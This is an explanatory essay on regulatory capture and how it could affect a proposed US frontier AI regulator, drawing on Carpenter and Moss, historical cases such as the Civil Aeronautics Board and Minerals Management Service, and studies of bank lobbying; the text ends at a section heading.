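# Capture of a frontier AI regulator: how likely it is and which safeguards reduce it

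## What regulatory capture is and who would regulate frontier AI

Regulatory capture is the steering of regulation away from the public interest and toward a special interest, usually the regulated industry. In the best-known statement of the idea, the economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries as a rule acquire their regulation, and that it works mainly for their benefit. His examples were modest, such as weight limits for trucks and licences for occupations. Later writers have blamed capture for much larger failures, including the financial crisis of 2007–2009 and the Gulf of Mexico oil spill of 2010.

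The same worry now applies to artificial intelligence. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and a frontier developer is a company that trains them. Some members of the US Congress want a federal regulator with power over these companies, of which there are only about five. A regulator that ended up serving the developers might leave the public little safer than before, or even less safe. How likely that is and what could prevent it depend a good deal on how one defines capture.

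### The definition

People use "regulatory capture" loosely, often for any decision that pleases a business. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) proposed a narrower definition that many later writers have adopted or adapted. Under this definition, capture occurs when regulation, either as written in law or as officials apply it, is "consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest" to serve the industry it covers, because that industry intended this and acted to bring it about.

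Showing that a rule has moved away from the public interest requires first defining that interest. Some people would define it by the repeated choices of democratic majorities, others by a calculation of costs and benefits. Carpenter and Moss do not settle on a definition. They ask only for one specific enough that a critic could show it to be wrong.

A lawsuit over credit cards shows how hard it can be to identify capture. In 1992 a Californian, Barbara Smiley, sued Citibank for charging late fees that she said broke state law. During the case, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the main federal regulator of national banks, proposed a rule that classed late fees as interest, which put Citibank beyond the reach of California's law. The Supreme Court deferred to the agency. This looks like capture, but Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, concedes while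 criticizing the agency's record that there was a respectable argument for the rule, since sparing banks fifty different sets of fee rules might make credit cheaper. The problem is severe in AI policy. In 17 interviews with AI policy experts in early 2024, Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, collected 14 distinct goals that regulation of general-purpose AI might serve.

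Carpenter and Moss count a regulatory shift in an industry's favor as capture only if the industry, or part of it, knowingly pushed for it, and they include this requirement in their three-part test of evidence. Firms can benefit from a rule without such intent, whether by coincidence, through an official's mistake, or because a rule that serves the public also suits them. Carpenter and Moss accept that their test will miss some real cases, since firms seldom document their pressure on officials, but they think false accusations of capture are the more common error.

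Groups other than the regulated industry can also capture a regulator. Carpenter and Moss use "regulated industry" as shorthand, and note that a labour union could twist regulation to its own ends, as could activists who value safety or the environment more highly than the public does. By the same reasoning, a campaign group could capture an AI regulator if it repeatedly got the regulator to put its wishes ahead of the public's, whether it wanted to stop AI development or only to protect its members' jobs.

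### Strong and weak capture

People who argue about capture often confuse how much harm it does with how a regulator comes to be influenced. What to do about the regulator depends on the amount of harm.

Weak capture reduces the net benefit of regulation but leaves it positive. Strong capture does so much harm that the public would be better off with no regulation, or with a wholly new regulator. Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, the closing chapter of the same book, express the difference as an inequality. Let B stand for the benefits of a regulation, K for its costs, and C for the loss from capture, which may consist of lost benefits or of added costs. A last term, η (the Greek letter eta), is a cutoff of zero or more: the net benefit a policy must reach before it is preferable to doing something else. Without capture, the policy is worth having if B − K is at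 least η. Capture is strong when

B − K − C < η

which is the same as saying that C is greater than B − K − η.

For example, suppose an AI regulator would bring benefits of 100 and costs of 40, and the cutoff η is 0, so that any positive net benefit justifies keeping it. The threshold for C is then 60. If capture reduces the net benefit by 25, a net benefit of 35 remains. Capture is weak, and abolishing the regulator would lose that 35. If capture reduces the net benefit by 70, the public is 10 worse off than with no regulator, and capture is strong. If reformers could replace the agency with a new one worth a net 20, it would make sense to set η at 20, and the threshold would fall to 40.

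By the same inequality, a little influence can sometimes be enough to make capture strong. If the regulator's costs had been 90 instead of 40, a loss of only 15 would have done so. Moss and Carpenter therefore distinguish the strength of capture from its pervasiveness, meaning how much the special interest has influenced the regulation, although they expect the two to go together in most cases. They suspect that some weak capture is nearly everywhere and that strong capture is rare. Weak capture is still worth fighting because, as Calabria argues in an essay on financial regulation, the aim is to make the benefits as large as possible, not merely to keep them above the costs.

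### False assurance

For a safety regulator, C also includes the harm that results when people trust its approvals too much, which is easy to overlook. Suppose the same invented regulator gives in to pressure from developers and approves models after only superficial tests. If this loses 45 of the 100 in benefits, the regulator is still worth 15, and capture is weak. But a hospital that would have run its own checks on a model now relies on the government's, and legislators drop a stricter bill because they think the problem is handled. If these reactions harm the public by another 25, C rises to 70, and the country would have been better off if it had had no regulator and people had stayed cautious about the models.

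In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon afterwards became US attorney general, advised a railroad president against seeking repeal of the law that had created the Interstate Commerce Commission, the railroads' federal regulator. Olney wrote that the commission "satisfies the popular clamor for a government supervision of railroads", while that supervision was "almost entirely nominal". He added that it would also protect the companies against hasty and hostile legislation. Carpenter and Moss point out that the letter is one interested man's prediction of how the commission could be used and doesn't prove capture, although historians and politicians have quoted it as proof ever since. Olney does clearly explain the logic of false assurance, and Carpenter and Moss add that an industry can always answer its critics by pointing to the existence of an agency.

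In a modern form of capture, a company does not need to influence the regulator's officials. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a proposed framework that would require the federal government's AI testing centre to evaluate each frontier model before release. The centre could not block a release, and if it missed its deadline the developer could go ahead. How much testing happened before release would therefore depend on whether the centre had the staff and tools to keep up. A company that wanted to release an untested model could lobby to keep the centre's budget small, and the public would still believe that the government tests every model.

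How much people would relax their guard is uncertain, and the figure of 25 is made up. But because they might relax it, a weak AI regulator is not necessarily better than none.

### How the influence gets in

Most people think of capture as an exchange of favours. A company contributes to the campaigns of legislators, who then lean on the agency, or officials go easy on a firm that may one day hire them. The movement of staff between a regulator and the firms it regulates is usually called the revolving door. Moss and Carpenter think that unspoken deals are much more typical in the United States than explicit purchases of influence. Threats can have the same effect as favours, because an official who would like to act in the public interest may hold back for fear of a lawsuit or political retaliation.

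In cultural capture, regulators sincerely adopt the industry's worldview and believe they are serving the public when they act on it. There is no deal, even an unspoken one. Kwak describes three channels. People more readily accept a position from someone they see as part of their own group (identity), someone they look up to (status), or someone in their social circle (relationships). All three can be present in one meeting. Kwak imagines an agency employee across the table from a bank's lawyer who went to the same law school, earns several times as much, and has children at the same school as the employee's. The employee may give the lawyer's arguments more credit than they deserve, even without taking anything from her.

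Kwak notes that this kind of influence is not always capture in the strict sense, because the industry's position may be a reasonable reading of the public interest. Carpenter and Moss apply the same test to it as to any other kind of capture, requiring both harm to the public and a deliberate effort by firms. The mechanism is gentle, but the harm can still be serious. An AI regulator whose staff came to share the developers' impatience with paperwork might drop a useful reporting rule, which would be weak capture if the rest of its work stayed sound. If the staff came to share the developers' confidence that their models were safe, and stopped looking hard at the test results, the harm could easily pass the threshold for strong capture.

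Information dependence is a regulator's reliance on the regulated firms for the facts and expertise it needs to judge them. By itself, it is not capture. An official who has to ask a developer how it trained a model depends on that developer but may still be loyal to the public. Moss and Carpenter draw here on the political scientist Nolan McCarty's model of regulation in highly complex fields. An honest regulator in such a field may make decisions that seem to favour industry because it needs specialised information that only business has. The result may be the best the public can get if the alternatives are to ban the activity or leave it unregulated.

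Some legal scholars go further and defend close relationships between regulators and industry. Reiss (2014) objects to calling such relationships "capture" at all, because the stigma hides their benefits. Industry usually has information that nobody else has, and shares it more readily with a friendly regulator. Tai (2019) explains in *Harnessing Industry Influence* that firms produce much of their information while trying to influence policy, so shielding a regulator from that influence also deprives it of the information.

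This seems right but incomplete, because dependence also gives firms a way to influence the regulator. *Regulatory Capture by Sophistication*, by Hakenes and Schnabel, models one way this could happen. Banks search for arguments against tighter regulation, and more sophisticated banks can more easily produce one that the regulator does not understand. The regulator cares about its reputation and will not admit its confusion, so it rubber-stamps the weak banks it wanted to regulate more strictly. This happens without any payment to the regulator or sympathy for bankers among its staff. The paper is theoretical and about banks, but an AI regulator could plausibly be just as embarrassed to admit that it does not understand a long technical argument that a new model is safe.

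### Rules that keep rivals out and rules that wear away

Capture can make regulation stricter or looser. In entry-barrier capture, established firms use regulation to keep competitors out. This was Stigler's main concern, and Wei and colleagues say it is what most commentators on AI mean by capture. The standard example is a licence for building powerful models. If the licence requires expensive tests and a large compliance department, today's leading developers can afford it, but a start-up might not be able to. Firms that want such rules do not always get them. Coglianese notes in an essay on Stigler that other people also have a say in the political process, which makes the outcome uncertain. Legislators can also write laws that avoid creating this barrier. In an announcement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, supporters of the current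 bill say that it spares smaller firms by covering only developers that spend very large amounts on AI research and development.

Corrosive capture is the opposite case, in which firms get rules or enforcement weakened. Experts interviewed by Wei and colleagues said that industry had tried to widen the exemption for open-source models in the European Union's AI Act. They said it had also tried to raise the computing power threshold above which a model counts as advanced, so that fewer models would face the stricter duties. Calling these attempts capture would require showing that they succeeded and that the public lost by it. Most of the experts did not think that US policy on general-purpose AI had been captured by early 2024. But a majority feared that capture would bring weak rules or none, whereas people in the public debate had mostly warned of excessive ones. Carpenter and Moss think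 that corrosion has largely replaced entry barriers as the usual form of capture in recent decades.

The right remedy depends on the direction of capture. Abolishing a licence that exists to shut out competitors lets them in, but abolishing rules that an industry has already weakened gives it the rest of what it wanted. For strong corrosive capture, Moss and Carpenter suggest replacing the regulator, as the US Interior Department did with its offshore drilling agency after the 2010 oil spill. An AI licensing system could suffer from both kinds of capture at once if its paperwork deterred newcomers and its safety checks were too weak to constrain the companies that completed it.

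### A regulator for frontier AI

A dedicated frontier AI regulator would have four main tasks. It would set safety standards for the most capable models and the companies that train them. It would test models before public release, and perhaps before companies used them internally. It would inspect companies, which could mean examining their records and security, investigating accidents, or stationing staff on their premises. And it would be able to delay or block the release of a model it judged too dangerous. Other duties would support these, such as receiving reports of serious incidents and licensing the outside auditors who check developers. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, explains that a July 2026 version of the act would give both of these duties to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security.

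In the United States, a frontier AI regulator is still a proposal. The commerce secretary had created a Center for AI Standards and Innovation within the Commerce Department, and as of June 2026 a draft bill would have given it a basis in law, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. That month President Trump signed an executive order setting up federal reviews of new frontier models. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes these reviews as voluntary, but practice may be stricter. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a bill requiring government approval before release would in effect formalise what the administration already does. As of December 4, 2026, they count three serious bills or drafts before Congress, all of which would put a new regulator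 in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Congress has passed none of them. Londono (2026) points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that the administration, which says it wants to regulate AI with a light touch, could veto any bill that does pass.

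## How to test whether a regulator is captured

If Congress creates a frontier AI regulator, somebody will almost certainly accuse it of capture. Lenient decisions will arouse suspicion among people who worry about dangerous models, and strict ones among start-ups that cannot afford to comply. Carpenter and Moss offer a three-part test for such accusations. To show capture, a critic should:

1. state a model of the public interest that someone could show to be wrong;
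2. show that policy shifted away from that interest and toward the special interest;
3. show that the special interest meant this to happen, and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

They call showing all three the gold standard. Someone who can show only one or two may well have found a real problem, but should be cautious about calling it capture.

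### Working through the steps

In a hypothetical case, a law requires an AI regulator to test every model that could seriously help someone make a biological weapon. The regulator starts by testing all models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. Two years later it doubles that threshold, and several models go untested.

The critic first needs a benchmark. In an essay for ProMarket, Carpenter suggests using the laws that Congress has passed, the president has signed and the courts have upheld. The law in this example is a good benchmark because it names a specific danger, and biologists could find out whether the untested models pose it. "Responsible innovation" would be a bad one, since almost any decision could be said to meet it. A law can't serve as the benchmark, however, if the complaint is that the industry got the law it wanted.

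Critics often allege capture without first defining the public good. Wallach, reviewing Carpenter and Moss's book in *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, finds this omission in one of the book's chapters, Susan Webb Yackee's study of rule-making at the US Department of Transportation. Yackee inferred capture where an industry was heavily involved in the process and consistently influenced the result, against the wishes of other political actors. Wallach objects that without an explicit idea of the public good, she cannot tell from her data whether businesses captured the agency or won the argument on its merits. Another common mistake is to treat waste as capture. A rule that costs more than it is worth may be unwise, but Carpenter notes that this alone does not make the agency captured.

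Second, the critic has to compare what the regulator did with what it did before or would otherwise have done. Doubling the threshold moved policy away from the law's purpose only if some of the models now exempt from testing are dangerous. If two years of tests had shown that models just above the old threshold were harmless, the new threshold may serve that purpose better. Useful evidence would include the test results, the advice of the regulator's scientists, and any change in how often it inspects or penalises companies.

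Policy can easily appear to have shifted toward industry when it hasn't. In 1992 the economist Kip Viscusi observed that large firms no longer wanted to change the federal limits on workplace cotton dust once they had paid to comply with them. He presumed they valued the cost of compliance as a barrier to new competitors. Carpenter and Moss reply that the rule could have lasted for more ordinary reasons, such as inertia, broad public support, or the difficulty of getting legislation through Congress.

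The third step is the hardest, and people who allege capture often skip it. The best evidence is usually in letters, drafts, meeting records and sworn testimony. If the developers had asked for the doubled threshold, and the regulator had adopted their reasoning over its own scientists' objections, the critic would have a strong case. Showing only that the developers stood to gain would not be enough because, as Carpenter and Moss point out, every decision looks suspicious if judged by motive alone.

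Even written evidence of intent may not be enough to show capture. Samuel Huntington and Marver Bernstein, two of the founders of capture theory, relied on Richard Olney's 1892 letter about the Interstate Commerce Commission. But the letter doesn't show what the railroads did afterward, or that the commission changed any decision as a result.

A critic also has to consider whether someone other than the industry caused the regulator's shift. Moss and Carpenter cite Sanford Gordon and Catherine Hafer, who studied the US Mine Safety and Health Administration and found that political appointees had a measurable effect on enforcement beyond the mining industry's influence. When voters elect a business-friendly government, inspectors may become more lenient without any pressure from mine owners.

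### Why gains do not reveal purpose

Stigler wrote in 1975 that the announced goals of a policy are sometimes unrelated to its results, so "the truly intended effects should be deduced from the actual effects." A researcher following this rule would work out who gained and who lost from a regulation, and conclude that it was meant to benefit the winners. This method is much quicker because the researcher doesn't need to search for letters or meeting records.

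Another economist, Roger Noll, warned that Stigler's rule comes close to tautology. Every regulation redistributes income, so anyone who looks for winners will find some. Suppose Congress requires safety tests for AI models. The largest developers gain if smaller rivals cannot afford the tests, while unknown start-ups gain if the tests are cheap and a pass reassures customers. The laboratories that run the tests gain either way. A researcher could therefore find a special interest behind any of these laws, including one that Congress passed purely to protect the public.

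Stigler said his theory would be contradicted if a group with more to gain and lower costs of political action lost to a group with less to gain and higher costs. That is a test of who wins political contests, and it doesn't justify inferring a law's purpose from its effects.

Carpenter made a related argument in 2004, using a mathematical model of a regulator that approves products, learns about them as it goes and responds to political pressure. Moss and Carpenter cite this work as showing that an industry, and its large firms in particular, can gain from regulation without capturing it. For example, an honest AI regulator that had already examined nine models from one developer would know how that company trains and tests its models, and could probably judge the tenth faster than a newcomer's first. The established company would reach the market sooner without having asked for a favour.

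Researchers have nonetheless drawn large conclusions from who gains and who loses from regulation. In 1987 Ann Bartel and Lacy Glenn Thomas found that the effects of US workplace safety and environmental rules fell more heavily on small firms and on industries in Southern states. They concluded that regulation had become "a predatory device". They rejected the objection that these effects were unintended, partly because Congress had shown little interest in reform. That lack of interest is weak evidence that Congress intended the effects. Some compliance costs are much the same for firms of any size, so they weigh more on small firms whatever Congress wanted.

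Counting how often a regulator's decisions favor industry is a sensible way to decide where to look for capture, but it doesn't establish capture. *Detecting and Measuring Capture* (Carpenter, 2014) finds that researchers have long shown correlations between regulators' decisions and industry's wishes, but that few have ruled out other explanations. The regulator may have been representing people who agreed with the industry, or the public's interest may have coincided with the industry's on that point.

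### The Civil Aeronautics Board

From 1938 until deregulation, the Civil Aeronautics Board decided which airlines could fly each interstate route and had to approve their fares. Carpenter and Moss think the Board is probably the American case that comes closest to passing the test for capture.

There is good evidence that passengers paid too much under the Civil Aeronautics Board. *Lower Airline Costs Per Passenger Are Possible In The United States*, a 1977 report by Congress's audit office, the General Accounting Office, estimated what less regulated airlines would have charged. It adapted a method from the economist Theodore Keeler, who had used data from an airline that flew only within California, outside the board's control. Between 1969 and 1974, actual fares were on average 22 to 52 percent higher than the estimates. Passengers would have saved roughly $1.4 billion to $1.8 billion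 a year, although they would have had fuller planes and perhaps fewer flights on some routes. The board itself had concluded that the system no longer served the public interest.

This evidence is less conclusive than it looks. The board's statute directed it to encourage competition and keep charges reasonable, but also to promote civil aviation, foster sound economic conditions and prevent "destructive competitive practices". Some protection of the airlines was therefore part of its job. Established airlines did get protection from new competitors, but they did not keep everything that passengers overpaid. Because they could not compete on price, they spent part of that money competing through more frequent flights. By the auditors' figures, about half of the seating capacity on domestic flights went unused in 1970.

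The evidence that the airlines brought this about is weaker still. At a Senate hearing in February 1975, Donald Baker, a senior antitrust official at the Justice Department, blamed the board's use of its discretion. He said that regulatory agencies had generally come under heavy influence from the industries they oversaw and had used their discretion to favour them. But Baker was a critic who wanted the law changed, and most of his accusation was about agencies in general. Carpenter and Moss conclude that "the proof remains elusive" on intent and action.

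The deregulation that followed also raises doubts about how firm the industry's hold was. Wallach recounts a history of deregulation by Martha Derthick and Paul Quirk, who found that the leaders of the most heavily criticised commissions came to accept the criticism and began the reforms themselves, and that industry resisted surprisingly little. The airlines may have had more power over the board in earlier decades, but showing that would require evidence from the records of those decades.

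### The Federal Radio Commission

In 1926 the US government lost its legal power to assign radio frequencies, and by 1927 stations were broadcasting over one another. That year Congress created the Federal Radio Commission, which had to fit 732 stations onto 89 wavelengths. The commission could have made more room by widening the band of frequencies used for broadcasting, but on April 5 it declined to do so for the time being.

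In the standard account, which the economist Thomas Hazlett did most to establish, existing broadcasters opposed a wider band because it would bring more competition, and the commission gave them what they wanted. The broadcasters had a motive and benefited from the decision, as the theory of capture predicts.

The commission held four days of public hearings just before the decision. In its annual report to Congress, the Federal Radio Commission (1927) described "united opposition" to a wider band from representatives of radio's art, science and industry. The witnesses it listed included broadcasters, equipment makers, engineers, a labour federation and the amateurs' league. The reason given in the official order was the "manifest inconvenience to the listening public" of any immediate change.

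An agency's own explanation is weak evidence of its motives, but *Rethinking the Role of History in Law & Economics*, a later study of the record, also found that every major interest group publicly opposed expansion. Broadcasters were divided, and some gave expansion its strongest support, so the commission's word "united" was too strong. According to Wallach, engineers feared interference from the new channels, manufacturers feared that existing radios would become obsolete, and amateurs did not want to lose frequencies to commercial stations. Hazlett had relied heavily on a single magazine.

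The capture claim fails at the third step. The supposed captors were divided and almost everyone else wanted the same decision, so pressure from broadcasters cannot explain much of it. Moss and Carpenter put the evidence for capture in this episode at "essentially zero". Listeners might have been better off in the long run with more channels, in which case the commission made a mistake, but there is no sign that broadcasters caused it.

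The case had served for years as support for capture theory. David Moss and Jonathan Decker explain in *Capturing History* (2014) that this can happen when a researcher uses the theory to infer what the parties must have intended, then counts the inferred history as evidence for the theory. To avoid this, researchers need to look for facts that would contradict the theory as well as facts that fit it.

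### The Minerals Management Service

On April 20, 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers and started a spill of about 4.9 million barrels of oil into the Gulf of Mexico. The Minerals Management Service, an Interior Department agency of about 1,600 people, regulated offshore drilling. It also leased the seabed to oil companies and collected the government's share of their revenue. *Captured by Disaster?* (Carrigan 2014) concedes that the agency looks at first glance like perhaps the clearest recent case of capture. Investigators had found bribery, lavish gifts, drug use and sexual relationships between agency staff and people in the industry.

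The best-known corruption was serious, but the employees involved did not inspect rigs. Carrigan, in *Reform in Real Time*, traces the scandal that broke in 2008 to a group of roughly 50 employees who collected companies' payments to the government in the form of oil and gas. Nine of the 19 accused had taken gifts. However, Carpenter and Moss cite press reports from 2010 about misbehaviour at an office in Louisiana and about inspectors who socialised with industry managers.

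Policy certainly moved in the industry's direction, but politicians and voters were also asking for that. Every law on the agency's work that Congress passed between 1995 and 2009 mainly encouraged offshore exploration or raised revenue. From 1982 to 1995, agency staff testified at 22 congressional hearings that dealt substantially with offshore regulation. Over the next 14 years there was one, and it was mostly about drilling on land. President Bush opened almost all federal waters to exploration in 2008, and President Obama announced a further expansion of drilling less than three weeks before the explosion. In Gallup polls, Americans put the environment ahead of economic growth by nearly four to one in 1990, but by early 2010 they put growth ahead by 15 percentage points.

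Carrigan's evidence makes it much harder to say that the oil companies caused the shift, but it doesn't rule out capture. People who tell pollsters that growth matters more than the environment have not asked for careless safety inspections. The companies also supported the push for more production and could have helped bring about the laws that the agency then followed, which could itself be capture. Settling the question would require separating the industry's influence on Congress from that of voters who wanted cheap fuel, which Carrigan's figures cannot do.

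The agency's conflicting duties also make the first step difficult. It failed terribly at preventing spills, but Congress had also told it to expand production, and it was doing that. An AI regulator ordered both to speed up American AI and to keep it safe would be equally hard to judge.

### Does the test miss too much?

Wallach calls Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture "exceptionally demanding". If even the Civil Aeronautics Board doesn't clearly meet it, the test may miss a lot of real capture.

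The test is most likely to miss cultural capture. Officials who sincerely share the industry's outlook may need no persuading, so there may be no incriminating memo. Wallach notes that Kwak considers this kind of influence pervasive, even though it may not meet the definition of capture.

Carpenter and Moss argue that cultural capture has to meet the same standard of evidence as any other kind, because intellectual fashions change for many reasons. They would rather miss some real cases than make false accusations, and they warn that people who allege capture on slight evidence often go on to demand that the agency or its rules be abolished. Loose standards would also inflate any estimate of how often regulators are captured. Wallach adds that alleging capture lets critics avoid explaining what is wrong with a policy, because anyone who defends it looks like a tool of the industry.

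Requiring proof of intent helps in deciding whom to blame, but it is less useful for designing a regulator. If dangerous models reach the public untested because officials have come to share the developers' confidence, the harm is the same whether or not the developers planned it. Proof of intent should matter a great deal before Congress abolishes an agency for being captured, but Congress should not need it for steps such as hiring some testers who have never worked for a developer.

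### Presuming capture

In *The Complexity of Regulatory Capture* (2012), the law professor Sidney Shapiro complains that the literature contains no workable definition of the public interest. He proposes presuming capture whenever an agency consistently adopts the policies favoured by the companies it regulates. The burden of proof would then fall on the agency or the companies, which could rebut the presumption by showing that these policies were the best the agency could do under its mandate to protect the public.

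Shapiro reasons that when Congress writes protective laws, it mostly tells agencies to protect people as far as is reasonable, given the costs and other considerations. Companies usually want the least demanding rules they can get, so if an agency keeps agreeing with them, something has probably gone wrong. The approach is also practical, because outsiders often cannot find out why an agency made a decision, whereas the agency can explain itself.

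But consistent agreement can arise in other ways. Companies may propose only what they expect the regulator to accept, in which case the regulator is influencing them. Or only the companies may know enough to draft a workable rule, which is likely to happen often in frontier AI. The presumption is also badly suited to entry-barrier capture, because an established company may want stricter rules than the public needs. Wallach cites Philip Morris, which lobbied for federal tobacco regulation in the 2000s, quite possibly to keep out new competitors. The Minerals Management Service could have rebutted the presumption, at least in part, by pointing to its orders to expand production.

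Shapiro's rule is therefore better used to demand an explanation than to conclude that a regulator is captured. A regulator that cannot explain why it keeps agreeing with the developers should be investigated using all three steps. Many signs that might prompt an investigation have innocent explanations, which the investigators would need to rule out.

| What an observer sees | What might innocently explain it |
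|---|---|
| Companies profit from a new rule | Every rule has winners, and one that serves the public may also suit the companies |
| Established companies get approval faster than newcomers | The regulator already knows their products and methods |
| Final rules closely follow the industry's comments | The industry had the better argument, or information that nobody else had |
| A leading company campaigns for regulation of its own industry | It expects the rules to make customers trust its products |
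| Inspections and penalties decline | Companies are complying better, or voters have elected a government that promised lighter enforcement |
| The industry stops objecting to a costly rule | Companies have already paid to comply, and see little chance of repeal |
| Officials leave for jobs at the companies | Few other employers need their skills |

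## How often regulators are captured

Many Americans, whatever their politics, assume that regulators eventually end up working for the industries they regulate. Carpenter and Moss call this fatalism, and suspect that it comes in large part from simplified economic models in which capture is almost inevitable. If the fatalists were right, there would be little point in designing an AI regulator carefully, or perhaps in having one at all.

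### What the theories predict

The political scientist Marver Bernstein argued in a 1955 book that regulatory commissions have a life cycle. A public campaign leads Congress to create a commission, which starts out eager to take on the industry. Then the public and the politicians lose interest, while the companies keep sending lawyers and experts to every hearing. The commission gradually becomes friendlier to the companies and ends up mainly protecting them. Richard Olney had predicted something similar in his 1892 letter, writing that the older the Interstate Commerce Commission got, the more it would "take the business and railroad view of things". Not all agencies follow this pattern. The Civil Aeronautics Board was nearly forty years old when it helped dismantle its own system for protecting airlines.

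George Stigler's 1971 theory treats regulation as something politicians supply in return for votes and money. Suppose a rule would cost each of 100 million consumers $2 a year and hand the resulting $200 million to five companies. Each company would gain $40 million, enough to justify hiring a team of lobbyists, but no consumer would spend time fighting over $2. The companies would therefore win, and an agency set up in this way would serve them from its first day. As Carpenter and Moss read him, Stigler thought capture by industry was "virtually inevitable and complete".

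Sam Peltzman, another economist, extended the theory in 1976 by letting the losers punish the regulator too. In his model, the regulator sets an industry's price so as to get as much political support as possible. Let *a* be the support it gains for each extra dollar of industry profit, *g* the extra profit from a small rise in the price, and *c* the support it loses among consumers because of that rise. The regulator keeps raising the price until

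a × g = c

At the price a monopolist would choose, a further small rise would add nothing to profit, but consumers would still resent it. The regulator must therefore stop below that price, so the industry never gets everything it wants. The regulated price is an improvement for the public if the industry would otherwise have been a monopoly. If companies would have competed, even a modest price increase leaves consumers worse off than they would be with no regulator.

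In Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole's 1991 model, capture is collusion between a firm and an agency that knows something Congress does not, such as how low the firm's costs are. Suppose the agency's silence is worth $10 million to the firm, but favours to officials lose half their value because the firm has to disguise them. The firm can then offer officials favours worth at most $5 million to them. Congress can prevent collusion by making an honest report worth slightly more than that to the officials, or by changing the firm's contract so that silence is worth less. Prevention is costly, but in the basic model it is still Congress's best choice. Real legislatures seldom set rewards so precisely, and some legislators may want the agency to be lenient.

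Only Bernstein and Stigler come close to predicting that capture is inevitable. In Peltzman's model, the outcome depends on how strongly each group reacts, and in Laffont and Tirole's, it depends on how Congress designs the agency. Carpenter and Moss complain that much of the later empirical research nevertheless set out to confirm that policy is for sale, instead of looking for the limits of that idea.

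### Bank lobbying and enforcement

Some of the most detailed evidence of industry influence comes from banking. When examiners find that a bank is unsound or has broken the law, they can order it to change its practices and, in the worst case, threaten its deposit insurance. *Lobbying on Regulatory Enforcement Actions* (Lambert, 2015) covers severe actions of this kind that three federal agencies took against US commercial and savings banks from 1999 to 2012, and compares banks that lobbied with banks that did not.

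Lambert found in the final version of *Lobbying on Regulatory Enforcement Actions* (2018) that regulators were 44.7 percent less likely to take severe action against a bank that lobbied. This difference is relative, so if a bank that did not lobby had a 4 percent chance of severe action, a similar bank that lobbied would have about a 2.2 percent chance. In a summary for the Cato Institute, Lambert adds that each further year of lobbying experience reduced the probability by 11.4 percent.

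Banks that lobby may differ from other banks in ways that also affect enforcement. Lambert controlled for size and for proxies for the six components of the examiners' own rating of each bank. He also used two instrumental variables, the distance from the bank's headquarters to Washington and the number of offices the bank had at the start. Such variables should affect whether a bank lobbies but have no separate effect on how examiners treat it. The number of offices is more doubtful because it reflects size, and regulators may hesitate to punish a large bank whose failure would hurt others, whether or not it lobbies. Lambert tried to address this by repeating the analysis without large banks.

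Even if lobbying caused the leniency, the banks might have deserved it, because their lobbyists could have shown regulators that they were sounder than they looked. Lambert tested this by comparing the performance of lobbying banks with that of other banks. The lobbying banks' default risk was 12 percent higher, and their return on assets was lower by almost half. This fits capture better than honest persuasion, although he concedes that some role for information is hard to rule out.

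Papadimitri and Wohlschlegel (2023), in *Informational Lobbying and Regulatory Enforcement*, reply that information may have mattered a lot. They point out that if lobbying protected wrongdoers, wrongdoers would lobby most, and a sensible regulator would investigate the firms that lobby first. In their mathematical model, a regulator with limited resources does better to promise lighter scrutiny to firms that show, at some expense, that investigating them would achieve little. Such a firm may be very easy or impossible to deter, or its violations may do little harm. The regulator can then spend its time on more worthwhile cases, so in the model lobbying never makes the public worse off.

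Papadimitri and Wohlschlegel examined 173 large US bank holding companies and their subsidiaries. Lobbying was associated with fewer enforcement actions when the parent company was well governed and more when it was badly governed. They treat good governance as a sign that a bank can manage risk, an ability examiners cannot easily observe. Lobbying was also associated with better later performance, entirely because of the well-governed companies. This is some evidence against Lambert's interpretation, but his sample covers many smaller banks, and both results could be true. Well-governed banks may also simply be better at lobbying. Papadimitri and Wohlschlegel conclude only that an informational motive "cannot be ruled out".

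Neither study shows that the agencies as a whole served the banks. Lambert's figures compare one bank's treatment with another's, in years when regulators were imposing an unusually large number of severe actions. An agency could be too soft on every bank that lobbied and still do much more good than harm. It could also treat all banks equally because the whole industry had captured it, and a comparison between banks would then not reveal the capture.

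### Laws and failed banks

*Bank Lobbying* (Igan and Lambert, 2019), an International Monetary Fund working paper, reviews evidence on banks' influence over both Congress and regulators. It relies mainly on four studies that Igan or Lambert wrote or co-wrote.

One of these studies, by Deniz Igan and Prachi Mishra, followed 47 financial regulation bills that Congress considered between 1999 and 2006. None of the bills that would have tightened regulation became law, compared with 16 percent of those that would have loosened it. Congress often considered several versions of the same proposal, so the researchers could see when a legislator changed sides. A one-standard-deviation increase in lobbying was associated with a 3.7 percentage point increase in the probability that a legislator would switch in favour of deregulation.

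Another study looked at the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation's auctions of failed banks between 2007 and 2014. The corporation, which insures deposits, had some discretion in choosing the winner. Bidders that lobbied banking regulators were 26.4 percentage points more likely to win. The researchers estimated that this cost the insurance fund $7.4 billion, or 16.4 percent of its total losses on the failed banks. Winners that had lobbied ran the banks they acquired less efficiently than other winners did, which makes it less likely that the corporation had good reasons to prefer them.

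These are large effects for fairly little spending. Banks reported spending $1.2 billion on lobbying from 1998 to 2016. Citigroup spent $5.47 million in 2016 and took in $17 billion in the fourth quarter of that year alone. Igan and Lambert suggest that banks need not spend much because their opposition is diffuse and unorganised, much as Stigler would have expected.

Igan and Lambert find the evidence consistent with capture, though they admit that the true motive for lobbying is "extremely difficult to pin down". Much of their evidence comes from the years around the worst financial crisis since the 1930s, when banks may have had more influence than regulated companies usually do. However, Lambert cites research on other agencies that also suggests capture, linking companies' political connections to weaker enforcement by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the Internal Revenue Service and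 the Securities and Exchange Commission.

### Business comments on new rules

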